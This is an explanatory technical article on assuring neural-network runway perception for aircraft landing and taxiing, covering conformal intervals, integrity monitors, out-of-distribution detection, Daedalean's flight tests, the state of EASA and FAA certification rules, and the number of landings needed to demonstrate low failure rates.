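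The repair has no formal guarantee. The shortfall in coverage can be as large as the difference between the error distributions for altered images and real photographs, and measuring that difference requires photographs with known poses. An engineer with enough such photographs could calibrate on them directly. The image-altering network had also learned from unlabelled photographs in the test collection, an advantage that a real mission might not have.

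### How this differs from a proof

Proofs and conformal intervals can both give a bound such as "the error is at most 1.4 metres", but the bound means something different in each case.

| | Deterministic bound | Conformal interval at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the image | Anyone, including an attacker, from a set that the engineer has defined | Chance, in the same way as for the calibration images |
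| What the number promises | No image in the set exceeds it | On average, 1% of images or fewer exceed it |
| What it leaves open | Every image outside the set | Which images exceed it, and by how much |
| Main practical obstacle | Large networks and realistic sets of images | Enough images with known true values |

Each of Luo and Liu's proofs covers one photograph and its altered copies, while a conformal interval's guarantee covers new photographs from the same source. However, the interval can miss the true value in 1% of those photographs, and an attacker could choose one of them. Even without an attacker, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the interval misses by, which could be 2 metres or 20 metres.

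Ladner and colleagues derived sets of possible poses from camera geometry. In a simulated landing, these sets contained the true pose in all 100 sampled cases, as they must if the proof and its camera model are correct. Conformal sets with exactly 90% coverage would miss the true pose in about ten of the 100 cases and still meet their guarantee.

Geng and colleagues propose widening the reachable set by measured path differences, which combines the two methods. The guarantee then holds only with the probability set by conformal prediction, and only for runs that begin and proceed under the same conditions as the calibration runs.

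## Checking each estimate during operation

Conformal prediction doesn't identify the images whose intervals miss the true value, so a landing aircraft also needs a way to check the estimate from its latest image. An integrity monitor performs this check during operation and determines whether the controller may use the estimate. If the monitor rejects it, the aircraft can switch to other instruments or abandon the landing.

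The simplest monitor, which rejects every estimate with a large predicted uncertainty, can miss serious errors. Valentin and colleagues warn that the predicted uncertainty can be small on unfamiliar images even when the estimate is badly wrong. For example, a network that mistakes a sharp taxiway edge for the end of the runway may output a standard deviation of 1 pixel because errors on sharp edges were small in training. A monitor therefore needs information besides the predicted uncertainty. It can check the estimate against the known shape of the runway, compare the image with the training images, or compare the estimate with earlier estimates and other sensors.

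### Testing whether the corners fit a runway

Satellite navigation has a similar problem, since a faulty satellite can cause a wrong distance measurement without warning. A receiver with more satellites than it needs can check whether the measured distances are consistent with each other. This check is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. In August 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted it to aircraft landing, using runway corners in place of satellites.

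Once the solver has fitted the six unknowns of the pose to the eight corner coordinates, two numbers' worth of information is left for checking consistency. The test works as follows:

1. The solver finds the best-fitting pose, weighting each coordinate by its predicted standard deviation σ.
2. The monitor calculates where the corners would appear from that pose. The differences from the network's coordinates are the residuals r.
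3. It divides each residual by its σ, squares the results and adds them up:

s = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

4. It rejects the estimate if s exceeds a threshold T.

If the errors are independent and follow the predicted bell curves, s has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that s exceeds T by chance is then e^(−T/2), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires T = −2 ln 0.001, or 13.8. (The printed Algorithm 1 appears to have its accept and reject branches swapped. The rule above follows the paper's text.)

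Suppose the best pose leaves a misfit of 2 pixels in each of the eight coordinates. If every σ is 1 pixel, s is 32 and the monitor rejects the estimate. If every σ is 3 pixels, s is 3.6 and the estimate passes. The test is therefore good at catching mistakes that have a small σ, which a check of σ alone would miss.

This check still depends on calibration, and the σ values in this system were about 20% too small on validation images. If the true errors are 1.2 times as large as predicted, s is 1.44 times as large on average, and the false-alarm rate at T = 13.8 rises from 0.1% to 0.8%. Increasing every σ by 20% corrects this but also makes real faults harder to detect.

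### Results on the LARD images

LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is a public dataset of runway images, most of them synthetic, with labelled corners. Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation. Their three networks had mean errors of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 pixels and processed 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop.

The researchers tested the monitor with the least accurate of the three networks. On unaltered validation images, s closely followed the chi-squared distribution. They then shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in every case, imitating a mistake the network had made on one image. A plot in the paper shows the resulting values of s clearly separated from the normal ones, but the paper gives no rates of missed faults or false alarms.

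The test was also easier than a real approach. Valentin and colleagues cropped each image around the known position of the runway, so the results exclude errors in finding it. They also split the images at random, which can put pictures of the same runway in both training and validation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoided this when they used LARD, because images of one runway are too similar.

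### Missed faults and false alarms

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. The table shows this trade-off for four corners, calculated from the chi-squared distribution. Fault size is the inconsistency the fault adds to the residuals, in standard deviations.

| False-alarm rate | Threshold T | Missed faults of size 5 | Missed faults of size 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 2% | 0.002% |
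| 1 in 1,000 | 13.8 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 23.0 | 38% | 1% |

At 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means one false alarm every 33 seconds on average. Bruvik and colleagues therefore allow only 1 in 100,000, or about one an hour. They also allow 1 image in 100,000 to have a pose error that exceeds its bounds undetected, and they reserve half of this allowance for faults. They assume that each of the four corners is faulty in 1 image in 10,000, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a fault. The monitor may therefore miss up to about 1.25% of the faults (0.000005 / 0.0004).

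A fault that the test misses 1.2% of the time has a size of about 7. Bruvik and colleagues calculate how far such a fault could move the pose and add a margin for ordinary noise:

bound = 7g + 4.6σ_pose

Here g is the largest pose error per unit of inconsistency across all corners and directions, and σ_pose is the standard deviation of the pose estimate. If the bound is larger than the landing permits, the aircraft must use other instruments even though the test found nothing wrong. With only four corners, g can be very large, which helps explain why the bounds along the runway reached hundreds of metres.

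No data support the assumed fault rate, and the result is sensitive to it. If each corner were faulty in 1 image out of 500, two would be faulty together in about 2.4 images out of 100,000, even if the faults were independent, and that alone would exceed the whole allowance. The test can't reliably protect against two faulty corners, because the two correct ones give only four numbers, which are too few to determine a pose. The artificial 184-metre shift moved both far corners and was still detectable, but other errors in the same two corners would fit a wrong pose exactly.

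### Errors that fit a wrong pose

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the corners' errors become more correlated. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit a wrong pose with no residual.

Suppose a bent camera mount shifts all four corners 10 pixels to the right. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, this looks almost exactly like a camera turned by 0.29 degrees. The solver changes the heading by that amount, and s stays close to zero.

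With an independent measurement of the aircraft's angles, the monitor would detect this error. The solver then has only three unknowns, which leaves five degrees of freedom for the test and raises the threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate to 20.5. On the earlier example runway, a sideways movement shifts the near corners by 1 pixel per metre and the far corners by 0.4. The best fit is a movement of about 12 metres, which leaves residuals of about 2 pixels at the near corners and 5 at the far ones. With σ = 1 pixel, s is 62, so the monitor rejects the estimate.

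Knowing the angles doesn't help detect an error that shifts the near corners by 10 pixels and the far ones by 4, because a sideways movement of 10 metres would produce the same shifts. Only a separate measurement of position could reveal the error.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Some landing systems have no spare measurements to test. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the Swiss company Daedalean developed and studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system's network outputs six numbers describing the runway's outline, and a formula converts them into the six numbers of the pose. The formula needs all six outputs, so a geometric test like the one above can't reject any of them.

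The system relies instead on detecting out-of-distribution images, meaning images unlike the data used for training and testing. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and Daedalean, calls this kind of check essential for guaranteeing performance on new images.

Daedalean's detector uses four networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. It combines their predicted uncertainties with the disagreement between their estimates and compares the total with typical values from training. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image. This improves on using a single network's predicted uncertainty, but all four networks could still make the same mistake and predict low uncertainty.

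Balduzzi and colleagues tested the detector offline on normal runway images and on false detections collected in flight, which contained no runway. The table shows errors calculated from their precision and recall figures, assuming that "positive" means accepted as normal, because that meaning fits how recall changes with the threshold.

| Threshold (1 = 99th percentile of training scores) | Runway images wrongly rejected | Accepted images that contained no runway |
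|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 (chosen) | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 0.9% | 12.4% |

The rows can be compared with each other, but the last column isn't a miss rate, because it depends on how many false detections were in the test set. Raising the threshold from 0.66 to 1.06 cuts false alarms by three quarters but lets through about ten times as many false detections. The examples of wrongly rejected runways were hard to see, very far away or very close, so a lower threshold also shortens the part of the approach where the system can provide guidance.

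Simpler detectors don't use the network. Dario and colleagues measure each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. They reject an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. If each check rejects 1% of normal images, the four together reject between 1% and 4%. These checks can catch fog or a badly exposed picture, but a road that looks like a runway could have normal values for all four.

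A network can be wrong about a familiar image or right about an unfamiliar one, so Dario and colleagues combine three monitors for a network that finds runways. One checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Another checks the image properties, and the third looks for unusual values inside the network. They propose judging every monitor by the hazard it removes, the hazard that remains and the correct outputs it discards. The discarded outputs matter because a monitor that rejected every image would remove all the hazard but make the system useless.

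Even the boundary of normal operation is hard to define. Only 64% of LARD's 12,212 original training images lay within the range of approach positions and angles that Dario and colleagues had specified. *LARD 2.0* adds a labelled band of conditions just outside the normal approach region, which should help researchers test monitors on the images that are hardest to classify as inside or outside it.

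### Flight tests in Florida

Daedalean demonstrated its system to the FAA in March 2021, using a Cessna 182 with a camera under the right wing. The report's summary lists 18 approaches over two flights, but its appendix lists 20. The out-of-distribution detector was unfinished and switched off, so the flights show what can happen without it.

On the first approach, the system began to provide guidance about 1.9 nautical miles from the runway. Its estimated angles stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track for most of the descent. Other approaches exposed several kinds of failure:

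- On the sixth approach of the second flight, the system locked onto an area outside the runway and provided wrong guidance. A similar failure occurred on the eighth.
- When a parallel runway came into view first, the system failed to lock onto the intended one. The uncertainty of its position became very large, and it correctly withheld guidance.
- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway.
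- Sharp manoeuvres made it lose the runway for a few seconds, because the onboard computer could search for runways only every 1.4 seconds.
- On some approaches, a wrong runway width in the database caused errors in distance and height.

Balduzzi and colleagues say that their later detector easily recognises the situation from the sixth approach. The detector would not have caught the wrong runway width, because the images were normal. A width that is 5% too small makes the estimated distance and height about 5% too small but leaves the approach angle correct. These flights can't give a reliable failure rate for the detector or the system, because there were few approaches and many were deliberately difficult.

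### Agreement over time and with other sensors

A single wrong estimate may stand out from the ones before and after it. Daedalean's system requires several detections in a row before it locks onto a runway, and a filter compares each new pose with the aircraft's expected movement. These checks remove isolated mistakes, but a river that looks like a runway in one frame will probably still look like one in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues found that most false detections in flight persisted in this way.

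They also found that errors in the runway's outline stayed correlated for about 3 seconds on the training approaches, or 18 frames at the camera's 6 frames per second. A one-minute approach therefore provides roughly 20 independent errors rather than 360, so agreement between neighbouring frames is weak evidence that an estimate is correct.

Calculations that ignore the connection between misses in successive frames can be far too optimistic. Suppose the runway detector misses the runway in 10% of frames and the system loses its lock after ten misses in a row. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that the probability of losing the lock during five minutes of tracking is only 1.6 in 10 million. They assume that the misses are independent, and say that a full assessment would have to account for the connection between them. A patch of glare that hid the runway for two seconds could cause all ten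 misses.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu) describes a monitor for aircraft taxiing that checks the network's outputs against rules about how they change over time. For example, it raises an alarm if the estimated heading error exceeds 10 degrees and doesn't return to 8 degrees or less within about 10 seconds. The monitor can then switch to a backup, such as estimating the position from the aircraft's previous movement, or stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator.

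The delay prevents alarms for brief errors that the controller would correct anyway, but the alarm can come too late. At 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline moves almost 9 metres sideways in 10 seconds, far beyond Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. The rule also uses the network's own estimate of the heading, so a network that always output zero would never trigger it.

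He and colleagues allow for signals from redundant sensors, which could expose such a fault. During landing, GPS can provide a separate position. Daedalean proposes using position data from such instruments to check whether the aircraft is within the permitted approach region, as do Dario and colleagues. But one reason to develop camera-based landing is to have guidance when satellite signals are unavailable or unreliable, and a monitor that needs GPS would stop working in those conditions. Inertial instruments could still supply the angles for a stronger geometric test.

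## What certification requires and how much evidence it takes

Before an airline can use a landing system with a network and a monitor, the manufacturer has to convince an aviation regulator that the two together are safe enough. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by three aircraft industry engineers (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), explains why the existing rules for aircraft software don't fit neural networks well. DO-178C, the software standard that EASA and the FAA accept, assumes that engineers can trace the code back to written requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Nobody can trace one of TaxiNet's weights to the requirement that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Measuring coverage doesn't help either, because every image passes through all the neurons, so a single test can reach 100%.

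Regulators and standards bodies are writing rules to fill this gap. In December 2026, most of them are still drafts.

### Binding rules and drafts

| Document | Latest status | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024, with obligations that start in phases | Binding law |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Guidance that EASA can apply to individual projects |
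| EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed on 10 March 2026, and EASA had not yet answered them in September | Draft |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | None |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026, comments closed on 12 August | Draft guidance |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Target date moved from June to 31 December 2026 | Draft industry standard |
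| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024 | Strategy |

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 (a notice of proposed amendment) as its response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal contains general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a second proposal will apply these standards to individual areas of aviation. Until EASA finishes both proposals, manufacturers have no final European rules on the evidence that a landing network needs.

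In the meantime, EASA works from its Concept Paper. EASA can refer to Issue 02 in the documents it writes for a particular certification project, although the paper is, by its own description, neither definitive nor detailed guidance. Its worked examples include Daedalean's landing guidance system and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing. Proposed Issue 03 extends the guidance to "advanced automation", which EASA (2026) says could include operations where the human user is remote or absent. An aircraft that landed itself without a pilot on board would fall into this category.

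ED-324 and ARP6983 are the same document, a joint standard by the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International. In August 2025, its committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025)). The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

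The standard's first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude the most critical functions. Aviation standards assign hardware and software a design assurance level from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, down to D, for minor ones. The draft goes no higher than level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will also exclude levels A and B at first. A landing network whose undetected error could cause a crash might well be assigned level A or B, in which case it would have no route to approval under either document.

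The FAA starts from individual projects instead of general rules. A manufacturer proposes a function and agrees with the FAA in an "issue paper" on what evidence will be enough. In its roadmap, the FAA favours beginning with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn in operation. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report published in June, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

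ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, but it is not law. For cars and aircraft, the AI Act leaves most of its high-risk requirements to the rules of each industry, so a manufacturer can't tell from the Act's timetable when a particular steering or landing network has to comply.

### What regulators have approved

No regulator seems to have announced approving a learned function that estimates quantities from camera images in a certified aircraft. The closest approvals involve simpler inputs.

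Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because it is only advisory and belongs to level D. Collins described the network, the conditions it is intended for, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network had to meet the usual requirements even though it is only one component of a larger system.

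In December 2025, Brazil's aviation authority issued a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks (ANAC, 2025). It did so in connection with a system on an Embraer aircraft that warns pilots when they may run off the end of the runway. EASA approved such a system for Embraer's E2 airliners in July 2026, after Brazil had certified it. This is probably the same system, although AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) mentions only "predictive algorithms". The E2 system uses the aircraft's speed, mass, flap setting and braking capability, together with the state of the runway (Le Journal de l'Aviation, *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe*, 2026).

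These functions are much easier to check than TaxiNet. Engineers can vary five or ten measurements over their whole ranges, and a verifier can split those ranges into smaller ones. For the cruising altitude, engineers can presumably also use the slower algorithm to calculate the right answer for as many test cases as they like. A runway image has hundreds of thousands of brightness values, and no formula gives the aircraft's true position from them.

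The next approval after runway warnings may be for a harder task. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois names detecting other air traffic as a likely candidate.

### Which evidence answers which objective

The table compares EASA's guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, with the characteristics of a trained model for which the FAA expects evidence. The codes are EASA's numbers for its objectives. The last column is a judgement about which kinds of evidence fit best when the model outputs a distance in metres.

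| Topic | EASA's guidance | FAA's characteristics | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Data that suit the intended conditions, without critical gaps | Data completeness | Test images from the whole domain, and a monitor that detects when the aircraft leaves it |
| Performance | Suitable measures, checked on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Precision, expected error | Share of errors above the tolerance |
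| Generalisation | "Quantifiable generalization bounds" (LM-04) | Level of confidence | Conformal intervals, upper limits on the failure rate |
| Robustness | Resilience to small changes, noise and abnormal situations | Sensitivity | Proved bounds, searches for failures |
| Explainability | Separate explanations for developers and users | None | Heatmaps, image edits, verified explanations |
| Monitoring | Recorded data for safety assessment and investigations | Behaviour outside the domain | Integrity monitor, stored images |
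| Deployment | No loss of performance on the onboard computer (LM-06) | Evidence about the deployed system | Tests and proofs repeated on the onboard version |

**Operational design domain.** The FAA wants data to cover "the domain of valid values for the input". For images, engineers have to describe this domain through conditions such as distance, runway width and light, because they can't cover every combination of pixels. Fremont and colleagues varied six conditions in their taxiing simulations, and dividing each into ten bands would give a million combinations. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives. An applicant therefore has to argue that the chosen bands are fine enough.

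**Performance.** The applicant chooses the performance measure, and the choice matters for a regression model because average error can hide a few dangerous estimates. The share of errors above the tolerance is more useful. The FAA's definitions class a model's output as intended behaviour if the input is within the domain, and as unintended behaviour if it is outside. An error of 10 metres on an ordinary sunny runway would therefore count as intended behaviour, so the error measures have to detect it.

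**Generalisation.** A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network performs on new data than on the data used to evaluate it. Suppose a network's errors can never exceed 10 metres and engineers test it on n = 10,000 independent images. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says with 95% confidence that the true mean error exceeds the measured one by at most

10 × √(ln 20 / 2n) = 0.12 metres

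An extra error of 0.12 metres on average could consist of 10-metre errors on 1.2% of images. The bound therefore satisfies the wording of the objective but still allows more than one dangerous error in every hundred images. A bound on the share of errors above the tolerance would be much more informative.

**Robustness** is the requirement that proofs fit best. The FAA defines sensitivity as "the change in the output with respect to an input perturbation", which is almost exactly what verifiers bound for regression models. A proved bound fully addresses sensitivity for one image and its perturbation set, but it doesn't address expected error, which the FAA asks about separately. EASA's guidance also includes abnormal situations, which are often too hard to define for a proof.

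A network can give slightly different estimates after engineers convert it for the onboard computer. EASA expects applicants to document every conversion and show that it does no harm. A proof about the original network does not show that the conversion is harmless.

### Whether regulators accept formal methods

EASA's guidance mentions formal methods, but regulators have not decided what credit they will give for a proof. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that such methods are "being explored as acceptable means of compliance", along with runtime monitors and automatic generation of test data. They also list robustness guarantees among the analyses that can support the generalisation objective. An applicant can therefore offer a proof, but should agree with the regulator beforehand on what credit it will receive.

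EASA also commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting its learning assurance objectives. Learning assurance is the planned work that gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The project studied generalisation, data completeness and model robustness, the topics where the guidance is hardest to turn into a clear pass-or-fail test.

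A regulator also has to decide whether to trust the verifier. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone independently checks all its output, but does need it if people rely on that output unchecked for safety. The same reasoning makes sense for a network verifier, even one that doesn't use AI. Even the best verifiers can contain errors, so a manufacturer can't submit only the verifier's result. A proof that a second, simpler program could check would be stronger evidence.

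### Explanations for engineers, investigators and pilots

EASA defines explainability as the "capability to provide the human with understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with detail and timing that suit the person. Issue 02 therefore puts explanations for development and for investigations after an event under AI assurance, and explanations for users during operation under human factors.

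Engineers need to find out whether the network relies on the wrong features. Bezzecchi and colleagues give "heatmaps for vision systems or rule extraction for neural networks" as examples of suitable techniques. The neuron patterns that Prophecy finds are a form of rule extraction. The summary by Bezzecchi and colleagues doesn't set an accuracy standard for heatmaps, so an applicant should confirm any suspicious area by editing the image. A verified explanation would give stronger support to an argument about robustness than to an argument that the network has learned to find the centreline.

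After an aircraft runs off a runway, investigators have to reconstruct what the network received and what it estimated, which requires the original images and the exact version of the network. Storing the images is manageable for taxiing. One of TaxiNet's colour images takes up 216,000 bytes uncompressed, so ten minutes at one image per second come to about 130 megabytes. With the images, investigators can later compute heatmaps or test how edits to the images change the estimates, which they could not do from recorded estimates alone.

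Pilots can make little use of a heatmap during a landing. An aircraft approaching at 60 metres per second covers 600 metres in ten seconds, and the heatmap doesn't show whether the estimated distance is right. Pilots would be helped more by seeing that the system has stopped providing guidance because it can't find the runway, or that its estimate disagrees with another instrument. The monitor and calibrated uncertainty provide this information.

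A clear warning may not help if the pilot has too little time or practice to respond. EASA cautions that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough without training, clear responsibilities and a way to take over. If nobody is on board, the explanations have to reach a remote operator, or the system has to respond to the warning by itself.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that if engineers can't fully understand a model's internal logic, EASA expects further safety measures against the remaining risk. Engineers will almost never fully understand a large image network, so monitors matter even when the explanations look sensible.

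### How many landings it takes to show a low failure rate

Suppose a landing system may have an unsafe error in at most one landing in 10 million, a rate of 10⁻⁷. Engineers could try to show this by testing alone. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n independent landings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. They can rule out any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest remaining value solves

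(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and for small p this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After n landings without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A single failure raises this limit to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to be shown | Landings needed with no failure | Landings needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
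| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million |

A test aircraft that made ten landings every day would need more than 8,000 years for 30 million. A hundred aircraft would still need 82 years. Twenty perfect approaches, about as many as in Daedalean's flight tests, would show only that the failure rate is below 14%. (Conformal prediction needs about 10 million runs for an interval at the same rate, but its guarantee is only an average.)

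The system would also have to be much safer than the target to be likely to pass. With a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per landing, the chance of completing 30 million landings without a failure is 5%. At a tenth of that rate, the system would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

Counting images instead of landings doesn't solve the problem, because the images from one approach are so alike.

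Simulation makes it practical to run enough landings. A thousand computers, each simulating one 30-second landing at a time at normal speed, would complete 30 million in about ten days. The result would apply only to the simulator, with its particular runways and range of weather. Engineers would still need evidence that failures are no more common in real landings than in simulated ones, and at a rate of 10⁻⁷, getting that evidence would again require an impractical number of real landings.

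Proofs don't rely on sampling, but each covers only a defined set of images, and real landings also produce images outside that set. If this happens in one landing in 1,000 and nothing is known about the network's errors on those images, the proof alone can only limit the failure rate to 10⁻³ per landing. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁷ requires either evidence that almost no landings produce such images or a monitor that detects them.

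### Dividing the requirement between the network and the monitor

A monitor allows each part of the system to have a much higher failure rate than the whole. Suppose the network makes an unsafe error in one landing in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 10,000. The rate of undetected unsafe errors is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

These rates are only an illustration, but they show what has to be measured. For the network, 3,000 landings without an unsafe error would be enough at 95% confidence. For the monitor, engineers would need 30,000 unsafe errors, all of them detected. (To have 95% confidence in both limits together, they would need about 3,700 landings and 37,000 errors.)

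Collecting 30,000 unsafe errors is difficult. If the network makes one in every 1,000 landings, it would take 30 million landings, the same number the division was meant to avoid. In practice, engineers have to produce the errors on purpose, by searching a simulator for failures, altering images or shifting the detected runway corners.

The monitor's miss rate then holds only if the artificial errors resemble those that occur in service. Suppose the monitor misses one artificial error in 10,000, but 1% of the network's natural errors place the corners so that they fit a wrong position perfectly. The monitor misses all of these. Its true miss rate is about 1%, and the rate of undetected unsafe errors is

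10⁻³ × 0.0101 ≈ 10⁻⁵

This is a hundred times the target, even though both measurements were correct. A common cause can have the same effect. If glare produces most of the network's unsafe errors and also weakens the monitor, a miss rate measured mainly in clear conditions underestimates how many of those errors the monitor misses.

A monitor that relies on other instruments is less exposed to such common causes. Engineers should also report the miss rate separately for each known type of error, because the overall average depends on how many errors of each type they happened to create.

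The multiplication also assumes that the aircraft is safe once the monitor has rejected an estimate. The pilot can abandon the landing at altitude, but may have less time to react just above the runway. A backup that relies on the same camera would not help. The safety assessment has to include these cases and the risk from landings abandoned because of false alarms.

A regulator won't automatically treat a network as less critical because it has a good monitor. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA won't lower the assurance level of a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. The manufacturer has to justify the network's level in the safety assessment and then meet every requirement for that level.

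### Does a good process show that the network is safe?

Much of the evidence that EASA and the joint standard require is about how engineers developed the network. Engineers have to document where the data came from, how they labelled and divided it, how they trained the network, and which tests each version passed. The FAA objects that the joint standard puts too much emphasis on this process and too little on evaluating the network that will fly.

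The objection is serious because training the same network twice on the same data, with different random starting weights, produces two different networks. The process and its records would be almost identical, but one network might confuse a side strip with the centreline while the other might not. Careful records can show that no test images slipped into the training data, but not that unsafe errors occur in fewer than one landing in 10 million.

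The committee responds that its standard is also based on performance. In its presentation to the FAA, it argued that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Engineers set requirements for performance and data quality at the system level, and the trained network has to meet them. The more severe a possible failure is, the more evidence the standard requires. A hazard assessment comes first, and if it results in a level above C, the manufacturer can't use the standard.

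EASA gives a similar answer. Its objectives for the trained network include tests on independent data and measurable limits on generalisation. EASA also keeps the process evidence because, as it explains in the September paper, a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. Test results mean little if the test images came from the same flights as the training images, and only the records can show this.

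These replies partly answer the objection. Performance requirements make engineers examine the network itself, and excluding levels A and B limits the harm an undetected weakness could cause. But neither provides a way to demonstrate a rate such as 10⁻⁷, a problem the standard avoids by excluding the functions for which it matters most.

The committee's presentation also says that a deployed model is software, and so is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This distinction works for conventional software, which either meets its specification or has a fault. A network that estimates distance is nearly always slightly wrong, and on some images it may be very wrong. It can be "correct" only if the requirement specifies how large an error may be, how often errors may exceed that limit, and under which conditions. That requirement has to satisfy both the FAA's demand for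 measured performance and the committee's demand for a controlled process.
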